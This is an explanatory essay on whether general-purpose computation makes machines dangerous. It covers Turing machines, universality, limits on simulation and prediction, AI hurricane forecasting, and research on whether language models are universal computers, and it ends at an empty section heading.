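# Whether general-purpose computation itself makes a machine dangerous, and what superintelligence adds

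## What is a general-purpose computer, and what is superintelligence?

A general-purpose computer is a machine that can run any program that fits in its memory. The same laptop can do a firm's payroll and play chess without being rewired. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence that ran on computers would be a program, so a general-purpose computer could run it, given enough memory and time. Whether the danger people see in superintelligence is already present in every computer therefore depends on what "can run any program" means.

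### Turing machines

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1936) asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for every formula of a standard logical system, if the formula is provable. To show that no procedure could, he first had to define a mechanical procedure. He began with a person calculating on squared paper, who takes in only a few symbols at a glance, has a limited number of states of mind, changes one symbol at a time and then shifts attention a short distance.

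A Turing machine keeps these features and drops everything else about the person. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. It also has a finite number of internal states and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

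Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, use a very small example called INVERT, which turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. It has two states, "working" and "stopped", and three rules:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0 | 1 | right | working |
| working | 1 | 0 | right | working |
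| working | blank | blank | right | stopped |

Suppose the tape holds 11001100 and the head starts at the left end. The first step changes the tape to 01001100, the next to 00001100, the next to 00101100, and so on. After eight steps the tape reads 00110011. On the ninth step, the head reads a blank and the machine stops.

No real machine has an unlimited tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that this idealisation ensures no function counts as uncomputable merely because paper or time ran out. It also strengthens negative results, because a physical computer cannot compute anything that a machine of the same kind with unlimited tape and time cannot.

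### One machine that runs all the others

INVERT can do only one job. Doing a different job requires building a different machine with a different table of rules. Turing avoided this by noticing that a table of rules is text, which can be written on a tape.

He gave an explicit code that turns every Turing machine into a number. Each state is written as D followed by some number of As, and each symbol as D followed by some number of Cs, with a plain D for the blank. L and R stand for moves left and right. In this code, the first rule of INVERT is DADCDCCRDA. Replacing the letters with digits turns that rule into 3132322531, and the whole of INVERT into the 31-digit number 3132322531731322325317313353117.

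A universal Turing machine is a Turing machine that takes such a description, together with an input, and produces the result the described machine would produce. Lima and colleagues write this as U(M; x) = M(x), where U is the universal machine, M the machine it imitates and x the input. In Turing's construction, one region of the tape holds the rules of M, and another holds a running record of M's tape, state and head position. U looks up M's current state and scanned symbol in the record, finds the rule that begins with that pair, applies it to write a new record, and repeats. U does this entirely by finding, comparing and copying strings of letters, and its own table contains no rules specific to inverting bits or any other task. U inverts bits when the tape holds the description of INVERT, and adds when the tape holds the description of a machine that adds.

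Modern computers work on the same principle, which engineers call the stored program: instructions and data sit in one memory, and the machine can handle a program as it handles any other data. Historians disagree about how much the engineers of the 1940s owed to Turing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him as one contributor among many. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a digital computer as having a store, a unit that carries out simple operations, and a control that ensures the machine follows its instructions in the right order. The instruction 6809430217, for example, might tell the machine to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the sum back in position 4302. Turing wrote that a computer with enough storage and speed could mimic any machine that moves in distinct steps between a finite number of states,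 but that somebody must program it afresh for each machine.

### The Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that yields its result in a finite number of steps and that a person could in principle carry out with pencil and paper, using no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets this definition, but a method that includes the instruction "think of a good opening line" doesn't, because following it takes ingenuity.

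Turing thought the thesis could not be proved, since it equates an informal idea with an exact one, and he called the arguments for it appeals to intuition. Some later logicians, including Saul Kripke, have argued that a proof is possible. Whether or not it can be proved, the evidence for it is good. Logicians have tried to define mechanical calculation in very different ways, such as Church's system of repeated substitution, and each definition has turned out to cover exactly the functions that Turing machines compute.

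People often mistake the thesis for the broader claim that a universal machine can do whatever any machine can do. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a myth and finds it in the work of several well-known philosophers of mind. Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can compute. Whether a physical device could compute more is an open question. The answer matters little for a superintelligence built from digital computers, since such a system is already a program. If a superintelligence were built from something else, the claim that every computer could run it would be an extra assumption.

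### The halting problem

Some questions defeat every Turing machine, and the best known is the halting problem: given a program and an input, does the program ever stop? Suppose someone had written a program H that always settled this correctly. One could then write a second program, D, which takes the description of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when P's own description is its input. D then does the opposite. If the result is "P stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if the result is "P does not stop", D stops at once. Now give D its own description. If D stops, then H must have reported that D does not stop, and H was wrong. If D runs for ever, then H must have reported that D stops, and H was wrong again. So nobody can write H. (Turing's own 1936 argument concerned a close relative of this question, whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever.)

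Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, which means that no single program answers it correctly in every case. Many individual cases are easy. INVERT, for example, halts on any finite string of digits because it moves one square to the right at every step and stops at the first blank. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) note in the glossary of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that the theorem still allows us to predict whether many particular programs will halt.

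### Real computers have finite memory

Every computer built so far falls short of a universal Turing machine in one respect, because its memory is finite. Turing wrote in 1950 that most actual computers have only a finite store, though one can imagine adding more as needed. The Manchester computer of the time held about 165,000 binary digits (roughly 20 kilobytes), which gave it about 10 to the power 50,000 possible states.

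The halting problem for such a machine is therefore decidable in principle. If the machine receives no new input, then within as many steps as it has states, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same loop forever. But nobody can wait for 10 to the power 50,000 steps, so the universal machine remains the more useful model of a real computer, as long as "any program" is taken to mean any program that fits in the computer's memory.

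As a running example, suppose a cheap programmable chip controls the temperature in a greenhouse. Its one sensor, a thermometer, turns a state of the world into input. Its two actuators, a heater and a motor that opens a vent, turn output into changes in the world. The chip reads the temperature once a minute. It switches the heater on below 18 degrees, opens the vent above 26, and does neither in between. It has 20 kilobytes of memory, about as much as the Manchester computer had.

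An old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of metal that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit, could do part of this job, but it can do nothing else. Turing's 1950 paper describes a similarly fixed device, a wheel that clicks round through three positions and lights a lamp in one of them. No input will make the wheel do arithmetic. The greenhouse controller's owner, however, could replace its temperature program with INVERT, a calculator, or a small chess program, and with unlimited extra memory the controller could run anything a universal machine can.

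### Universality is cheap

A machine that can run every program can be simple. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky found a universal Turing machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table of rules has at most 28 entries. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the later competition to find smaller ones, in which Neary and Woods found several of the smallest machines known at the time.

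The most striking case in their survey is Rule 110, which has no head or internal states, only a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, every cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The whole rule fits in a table of eight lines, one for each possible pattern of three cells. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless all three cells are 1, and otherwise it becomes 0. Rule 110 is universal, provided the row starts with a fixed pattern repeating endlessly on either side of the input. Some games are also universal, including Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of squares, and the card game Magic: The Gathering.

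A machine can be too small to be universal. Neary and Woods report proofs that no standard machine with two symbols and either two or three states is universal. Researchers are still working out how small a universal machine can be. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) proves that no two-state machine whose every step can be run backwards is universal. The smallest known universal machine of this kind with three states uses 600 symbols.

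In the 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer designer Stanley Frankel pointed out that a universal computer need not be very complex, and several groups built deliberately minimal machines. They found that the simpler the hardware, the harder the programming. A universal machine can be so simple because whoever writes the program does nearly all the work. In Minsky's machine and Rule 110, for example, the table is tiny because the initial tape or row has to contain all the detail of the desired computation.

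### Superintelligence, and the puzzle

Alfonseca and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's informal definition of a superintelligence as an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The comparison is with the best people rather than the average, and "practically every field" excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. The definition covers what a superintelligence can do, not how it works. Researchers have also tried to define it more exactly. Some score performance over many tasks, while Alfonseca and colleagues give a formal definition that mainly requires universality and a connection to the outside world.

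If a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is a program, the theory of computation implies that the greenhouse controller could run it, given enough memory and time. So could a row of cells obeying Rule 110. What, then, could a superintelligence have that the controller lacks?

Turing considered a version of this question in 1950, when he asked whether digital computers could pass for human in conversation. He wrote that because all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, it is enough to ask whether one particular computer would succeed if it were given enough storage, enough speed and an appropriate program. A computer can be universal and still lack all three. The controller has 20 kilobytes of memory and a slow processor, and its program compares a temperature with two numbers.

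A machine's design and memory determine which programs it could run. The controller's 20 kilobytes of memory could hold any one of about 10 to the power 50,000 different patterns of digits, and the pattern there now determines what it is running. A statement that is true of the range of programs a machine could run, such as "one of them plays good chess", may be false of the machine on the bench. Only the loaded program controls the heater and the vent.

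## Can an ordinary computer already simulate whatever an advanced AI could?

A universal machine can run any program, but people fear or welcome superintelligence for what it might do in the physical world, such as designing medicines or weapons. Much of that work would rely on simulating physical systems, or computing step by step what they would do. An ordinary computer can already simulate almost any physical system in principle, but it often can't in practice, and most of the obstacles would also limit a superintelligence.

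### Deutsch's principle

*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, by the physicist David Deutsch (1985), turned the Church–Turing thesis into a claim about nature. Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. "Finite means" requires that each step take some minimum time, involve only a finite part of the machine, and follow a rule that can be written out in full. A simulation is perfect if some program makes the machine a black box that no experimenter could tell from the real system by preparing inputs and measuring outputs.

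A Turing machine fails this test if classical physics is true. In classical physics, a position can take any value along a continuous line, but a Turing machine's possible inputs form a countable list, so most starting positions have no exact description. Engineers use successive approximations instead. For a greenhouse, an approximation is good enough, because a program that predicts the temperature to a thousandth of a degree is already more precise than the thermometer.

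Deutsch then described a quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of distinguishable states. Black hole theory suggests that everything inside a closed surface is such a system. For a surface of one square metre, the formula he cites allows at most about e to the power 10^69 states, which is finite but far too many for any real computer's memory to represent. His quantum computer does certain jobs faster than a Turing machine, but it cannot compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't.

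*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. That is correct, and Deutsch also considered it a conjecture. He gave it the same standing as the conservation of energy, which physicists keep for as long as their well-tested theories agree with it.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) makes a bolder objection. It argues that a complete theory of physics must contain truths no algorithm can reach, and that no computer could therefore simulate the universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this would follow only if some physical process required solving an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found such a process. The reply seems right. A universal Turing machine can run any program step by step, even though no program can decide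 in every case whether the run will end. Likewise, some questions about a physical system's distant future could be undecidable even if each of its steps were easy to compute.

So the principle is probably true, or close to true, but it means only that a suitable program exists. Someone still has to find a correct model of the system, measure its starting state, and provide enough computing time and memory to run the simulation.

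### The cost of exactness

When an ordinary computer simulates a quantum system, it runs out of memory first. Some particles have a property that is always measured as either "up" or "down". An exact description of one such particle needs two numbers, one for each value, which determine the odds of each result. Two particles have four combinations (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and each combination needs its own number. A system of n particles needs 2^n numbers, so each extra particle doubles the list.

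| Particles | Numbers needed | Memory, at 16 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 18 million gigabytes |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | more than one number for every atom in the observable universe |

The greenhouse controller's 20 kilobytes could hold the exact state of ten particles but not of eleven. No classical computer will ever hold the full list of numbers for 300 particles, even if an advanced AI programs it.

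Physicists seldom need the full list. Quantum Monte Carlo methods estimate the quantities of interest from random samples, and they work well on many materials. However, *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) cites a proof that they fail for one class of phenomena, which includes the fractional quantum Hall effect. In this effect, electrons confined to a thin sheet in a strong magnetic field behave as if their charge had split into fractions. A quantum computer doesn't need the list, because 300 of its two-state elements can take on the state of the 300 particles. Both a superintelligence and a university could use such a machine.

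The computing power needed to simulate a larger system depends on how much detail the simulation includes, and nobody knows how much detail the human brain requires. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations a second if it were enough to model each nerve cell as a unit that fires pulses, and about 10^43 if every molecule mattered. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) considers a less demanding goal, a machine that performs the brain's tasks equally well by any method. Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

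The fastest supercomputers now exceed 10^18 operations a second. If Carlsmith's central guess is right, hardware that could match a brain has existed for years, but without the necessary program.

### Chaos and measurement

A computer with a perfect model and unlimited memory would still need the starting conditions of the system it was simulating. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather program from a printout that gave one value as 0.506 instead of the 0.506127 the machine had been using. The new run followed the old one for a while and then lost all resemblance to it. Systems that magnify small differences in this way are called chaotic.

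A toy example shows why better computers don't help much. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop anything in front of the point, and repeat. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step removes the first digit after the point. Suppose an instrument measures the starting number to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million. The forecast is good for 20 steps. After that it is no better than a guess, even though the computer does the doubling without error, because the remaining digits were never measured. Forecasting 40 steps would take a measurement good to about one part in a trillion.

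The atmosphere is far less tidy than this, but its forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared the US National Hurricane Center's 2025 forecasts with what the storms did. In the Atlantic, the centre's predicted storm positions were off by an average of 20 nautical miles after twelve hours and 162 after five days. Both chaos and flaws in the models contribute to that growth. A superintelligence could ask for more weather balloons and make better use of their readings. But it could not compute a measurement that nobody took, and quantum mechanics limits how exactly anyone can know a particle's position and speed together.

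### Predicting the world from inside it

Suppose now that a machine has the right model and complete data, and tries to simulate the whole world an hour ahead in full detail. Because the machine is part of the world, the simulation must include every step the machine will take during that hour, including the steps of the simulation itself. To finish early, the machine would have to compute everything that happens in that hour, including all its own steps, before it had taken those steps. It would also have to store the state of the whole world in its memory, which is only a small part of that world. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) also describes simulating the universe at full scale from within as impossible.

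The physicist David Wolpert proved in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* that no computer can be relied on to predict every system before the event, even if it only has to predict systems outside itself. His proof resembles the liar paradox and uses two computers. In a simplified version, machine A is asked whether B's answer will be "yes", and machine B is asked whether A's answer will be "no". If A answers "yes" and is right, then B has answered "yes", which is wrong because A didn't answer "no". If A answers "no" and is right, then B has answered "no", which is wrong because A did answer "no". At least one of the machines must therefore answer wrongly or fail to answer in time.

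Wolpert's result covers infinitely fast computers, computers more powerful than any Turing machine, and computers whose input contains the correct answer. It also covers a "computer" that includes human beings, and it doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. It assumes that the universe has room for a second machine as capable as the first, which is true of anything people are likely to build. The same paper rules out infallible observation and infallible memory. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) later showed that devices which observe, predict or remember share one mathematical structure, with limits that hold whatever the exact laws of physics are.

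The theorem guarantees that every predictor, whether a laptop or a superintelligence, fails somewhere, but it doesn't establish how often or on what. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the motions involved are regular enough to work out with a short calculation. A superintelligence that erred only when another machine was built to contradict it would still be a formidable forecaster.

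### Weapons calculations

Despite these limits, ordinary computers have run highly consequential simulations. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer funded by the United States Army, was built to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Its first large job, in the winter of 1945–46, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Two physicists from Los Alamos, Nicholas Metropolis and Stanley Frankel, prepared it. (Frankel later argued that a universal computer could be very simple.) The machine had no stored program, so its operators set up the problem with cables and switches.

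The calculation left out effects that the designers could not yet handle, and reviewers in 1946 found the results encouraging. By 1950 further work, some by hand and some again on the ENIAC, had shown that this design would fail. The computer's arithmetic was correct both times, but the first model was wrong, and people had to discover that.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and has since relied heavily on simulation to judge whether its existing weapons still work. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that performs more than 10^18 operations a second, exists mainly for this purpose. The core of the method is still known physics. Programs written by people calculate it in small steps, and scientists check the results against records of past tests. The government needed physicists, test data and a great deal of money to do this, but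 not a machine that thinks.

### Weather forecasts with and without learning

Weather forecasting shows more clearly what AI contributes, because physics-based and learned programs now forecast the same storms, and both sets of forecasts can be checked against what happened.

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and repeatedly solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture for each box. A learned model makes its forecast without solving these equations. Lang and Magnusson (2025) describe the usual method in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. The model is trained to predict the next recorded state of the atmosphere from the current one, and when it forecasts, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

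Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, takes in the two most recent states of the world's weather, six hours apart, and produces the next one, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. In each run, 32 random numbers slightly change the result, which lets forecasters generate many plausible forecasts from one starting point. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of almost 5,000 past storms.

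In 2025 the National Hurricane Center used AI models in its daily work for the first time. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the forecasts on the same sets of cases. The errors below are average distances, in nautical miles, between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
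| Google DeepMind (average of many runs) | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| National Hurricane Center, official | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| European physics model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US physics model (average of many runs) | 100.4 | 192.3 | 77.3 | 165.2 |
| US physics model (single run) | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| Baseline from past storms only | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |

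At three days, the learned model's error was about a third smaller than the best physics model's in the table. At five days, it kept that lead in the Pacific but had almost none in the Atlantic. The samples are small, with 59 forecasts at five days in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific. Averaging many runs also cancels some of the error, which gives the learned model an advantage over any single run, as Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. The fairest comparison is therefore with the averaged US model, which the learned model beats in all four columns of the table.

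It was less dominant in forecasting wind strength. In the Atlantic, three days ahead, its average error was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's, compared with 16.2 for a US physics model built for hurricanes. In the eastern Pacific, five days ahead, its average error was 16.7 knots, compared with only 12.0 for the hurricane model.

The pattern has held so far in the 2026 season. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that up to September 6, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30 per cent better than the centre's, and the two were about equally accurate on wind strength. Meszaros (2026) recounts in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October the conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head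 for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. The human forecasters' predictions are still steadier. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, the track predicted by DeepMind's model jumped from run to run, which makes it harder to decide whether to evacuate.

The saving in computation is larger than the gain in accuracy. DeepMind's model produces a 15-day forecast in about a minute on a single specialised chip. The company now produces 1,000 versions of each large forecast, up from 50, and runs most of them on 256 chips in parallel. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned system alongside its physics-based one and finds that the learned system is over ten times faster and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy.

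DeepMind's model can give a better forecast with much less computation, presumably in part because a full simulation computes a great deal that makes no difference to where the storm goes. The model works on a grid of 28 kilometres, which the company describes as 100 times coarser than traditional models, and even a version with a 111-kilometre grid performs well. Forecasters had believed that predicting a hurricane's strength required very fine detail, and researchers do not yet know why the coarse grid is enough.

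Learned shortcuts can also fail in ways that equations don't. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks well, but its forecasts of wind strength were, by Lowry's account, worse than a simple average of past storms. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* shows this fault in forecasts of Hurricane Fausto in July 2026. The uncorrected forecasts made the storm far too weak, and a small added correction brought them close to what happened.

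Michigan Public (2025) reported that such models "don't know anything about physics" and quoted James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, on how they instead find subtle patterns in historical records. That is fair as a description of the programs, since nobody wrote the equations of motion into them. But sixty years of ordinary simulation helped make this shortcut possible. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, so ECMWF ran a physics model over decades of observations to reconstruct the state of the whole atmosphere hour by hour. Alet and colleagues trained on that reconstruction. ECMWF's learned system also still needs a physics model to work out the current weather before it can make a forecast. Forecasts that use the history of storm tracks without the current state of the atmosphere have an error more than four times DeepMind's at three days, as the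 last row of the table shows.

### Choosing what to simulate

The learned weather model is a program for a general-purpose computer. Google DeepMind has released it for download, and a small version can be run free from a web browser, using a single chip in one of Google's data centres. With enough extra memory, the greenhouse controller could produce the same forecast, but only long after the hurricane had passed. So the learning found a very useful program that general-purpose computers could already have run, but that no meteorologist had managed to write by hand.

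A more capable AI might find many such shortcuts, in chemistry or biology as well as in weather. It might also be better at judging which simulations are worth running, which could matter as much as speed. Suppose a computer takes an hour to test one candidate medicine, and there are a trillion candidates. Testing them all would take more than 100 million years. A chemist or an AI with good enough judgement to cut the list to a thousand would have the results in six weeks, using the same computer and program.

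Judgement about what to simulate also has limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that AI may go well beyond human ability, but that this would not make it omnipotent, and nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or reshape matter at will. If a disease depends on a fact about human cells that nobody has measured, no simulation will reveal it, and a person or a robot will have to measure it in a laboratory.

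## Are language models better general-purpose computers than ordinary ones?

A learned weather model does one job, but a language model attempts whatever task its user types. It can write a sonnet, correct a program or summarise a contract without any change to its internal numbers, much as a computer changes jobs without rewiring. Researchers have proved that some language models are universal, but this is a poor explanation for their range. Far simpler devices are universal too, and all a universal machine does is follow exact steps, which several leading language models have done badly when given a long list of them.

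### Finite windows and outside memory

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time, and this limit is its context window.

If the program always picks the most likely token, the next token depends only on the contents of the window. A window can have only finitely many different contents, about 10 to the power 20,480 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that the model is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. The Manchester computer had the same limitation, and extra memory removes it in both cases.

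Schuurmans gave the extra memory to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model. A small program fetched an instruction from the memory, filled in the symbol at the current position on a simulated tape, passed the text to the model, and stored the results that the model's answer specified. The instructions described U15,2, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols found by Neary and Woods. The model answered correctly in all 29 cases needed to simulate it, which together covered every combination of state and symbol.

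A printed table with 29 lines would have worked just as well as the model. Even so, the model's behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if X, do Y, otherwise do Z".

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, observe that if the software around a language model can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever model it contains. They also show that a system is a finite automaton if it handles long tasks in a common way, by replacing old text with a short summary when the context window fills up, and has no other memory.

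### How Gemini 1.5 Pro passed as a universal machine

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did without the separate memory by changing which part of the text the model reads. Normally the window covers the most recent tokens. In their version, it starts at the beginning of the text and moves forward one symbol at a time, while the model adds its output to the end. The text then serves as the memory, and it can grow without limit.

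This procedure matches a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system is a list of rules for rewriting a string. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the start of the string, adds that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. With the rules "0 gives 1" and "1 gives 0", the string 1100 becomes 1000, then 0000, then 0001, then 0011, which is the same result as INVERT.

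Simulating a Turing machine this way is harder, because the machine's head moves in both directions and the string only rotates. Schuurmans and colleagues attached a marker to the symbol under the head and used rules that read the first two symbols of the string. Moving the marker left is easy. When a symbol reaches the front and its right-hand neighbour carries the marker, the rule writes that symbol back with the marker attached. No symbol can be read together with its left-hand neighbour in the same way, so to move the marker right, two signals circle the string at different speeds until the slower one reaches the correct position. By their formulas, if the string has 100 symbols, one step of the Turing machine to the left takes 200 calls to the language model, and a typical step to the right takes 980,400.

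Applying this method to U15,2 gives a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Sixteen of the rules write two symbols instead of one. Without them the string could never grow, so the system would not be universal.

Finally, they put the list of rules into a single prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, followed by the two symbols to be matched. They set the model to always choose the most likely token and tested every rule, and it gave the correct output in all 2,027 cases. Because no other case can arise, this amounts to a proof that the model, with that prompt and enough calls, can run any program.

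The proof is sound, but the model's only task in it is to look up a pair of symbols in a list it was given. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, a table showing which symbol follows each run of three, can do the same. Such tables are a far older and cruder technique than Gemini, and nobody would expect one to explain a contract.

### Untrained models are universal too

Schuurmans and colleagues offered a conjecture, which they called extreme, that a language model whose internal numbers are random is already a universal computer with probability close to 1. If so, training on human text would only make its behaviour understandable to people.

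In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested this with a slightly smaller Lag system of 1,857 rules. They left the random models unchanged and trained two small networks to translate between the Lag system's symbols and the models' inputs and outputs. Above a minimum size, models of several designs applied every rule correctly. They also report a prompt in ordinary language that makes a trained model, Meta's Llama 4, apply all 1,857 rules correctly.

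This is good evidence for the conjecture, although checking particular random models doesn't prove it for nearly all of them, and training the translators was itself a form of programming. It is also strong evidence that universality doesn't explain what AI models can do. A model is universal both before and after training, but it answers English questions with gibberish until it is trained.

Lewandowski and colleagues say that training adds "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. They also argue that when a language model fails a reasoning test, the fault in principle lies with the prompt, because some other prompt would have worked. This is true only in the sense that a greenhouse controller with unlimited memory could translate French if it had the right program, and finding the right prompt or program may be the whole difficulty.

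### Proofs about transformers in general

Other researchers have asked what the transformer, the design behind most language models, can compute with suitably chosen internal numbers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces this work to a construction by Jorge Pérez and colleagues. In their construction, the transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, and each token records the new state, the symbol written and the movement of the head.

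Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The transformer acts as a universal Turing machine, and the prompt acts as the program on its tape.

These proofs simplify how a transformer uses earlier text. A real transformer gives every earlier token some weight, using a formula called softmax, whereas the proofs put all the weight on the tokens with the highest score. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps. Softmax makes it hard to pick out the exact position of a Turing machine's head but is well suited to counting, so the proof simulates a counter machine instead, which stores a few whole numbers, adds to or subtracts from them, and checks whether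 they are zero. For arbitrary inputs, the transformer also needs information about how far apart tokens are, because without it this construction cannot even recognise palindromes.

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to the models people actually use. Cui and colleagues object that many of the proofs let the window or the numerical precision grow with the length of the problem, which in effect replaces the model with a larger one whenever it runs out of room. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision is not universal. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to every computer with fixed memory, so it doesn't favor ordinary computers. A more practical comparison is how many steps a language model and an ordinary computer can each carry out before making a mistake.

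### Tests on random Turing machines

Lima and colleagues, whose INVERT example appeared earlier, measured this directly. They generated 116 random Turing machines with two, four or eight states, starting tapes of 8 to 64 symbols, and runs of 8 to 128 steps before halting. They asked four language models to act as the universal machine: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

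The prompt broke each step of the Turing machine into seven smaller operations, such as finding the current state, looking up the matching rule and making the substitution. The model had to explain each operation and then print the new tape. Software checked the tape and ended the run at the first error. Every model attempted every machine twice, once with the full record of its earlier steps and once with only the instructions and the current tape. The 928 runs cost about $372 in total.

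| Model | Cost with full record | Cost without record | Completed any 128-step run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $198.67 | $71.14 | Yes, with full record |
| GPT-5.2 | $41.09 | $6.21 | Yes, with full record |
| GPT-5.4 | $33.59 | $11.66 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $4.11 | $5.34 | No |

(Some of the low costs reflect early failure, since a run that ended at the third step used few tokens.)

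Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy was below 25 per cent from 60 steps onwards. Accuracy here means the share of runs still free of error, among those that should have lasted that long, so the model's accuracy at any single step was much higher. If errors were equally likely at every step, an error rate of about 2.3 per cent per step would leave a quarter of the runs intact after 60 steps. Even small error rates make long computations likely to fail, so a machine must average fewer than one error per million steps to have an even chance of completing a million.

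Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every test in the universality proof, and a later Gemini model failed in this experiment, because the tasks differ. In the proof, the model could receive only 2,027 different inputs, and the researchers had checked them all. In this experiment, the rules and the tape varied from run to run, so nobody could check every input in advance. Keeping the record of earlier steps helped, presumably because the correct steps served as worked examples.

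The results may not hold for the newer models Google and OpenAI have since released, and Lima and colleagues left most settings at their defaults. The ranking doesn't follow the order of release. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the oldest of the four models, and GPT-5.2 did better on long runs than its successor, GPT-5.4.

If a model can run code, it can instead write a short program that simulates the Turing machine and report the answer. Lima and colleagues' software includes such a program in Python, which follows the same seven operations as the prompt.

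The greenhouse controller could run that kind of program too. Each machine in the experiment needs at most 24 rules and fewer than 200 squares of tape, which fit easily in 20 kilobytes. All 116 machines together take 5,568 steps. Even if each step took a hundred instructions, a chip running a million instructions a second would finish in about half a second, almost certainly without an error.

The chip executes Turing machines faster, more cheaply and more reliably than any of the four models, but it is far less capable. Unlike the chip, any of the four could explain what a Turing machine is, or write the controller's temperature program from a one-sentence request.

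### Training models to imitate Turing machines

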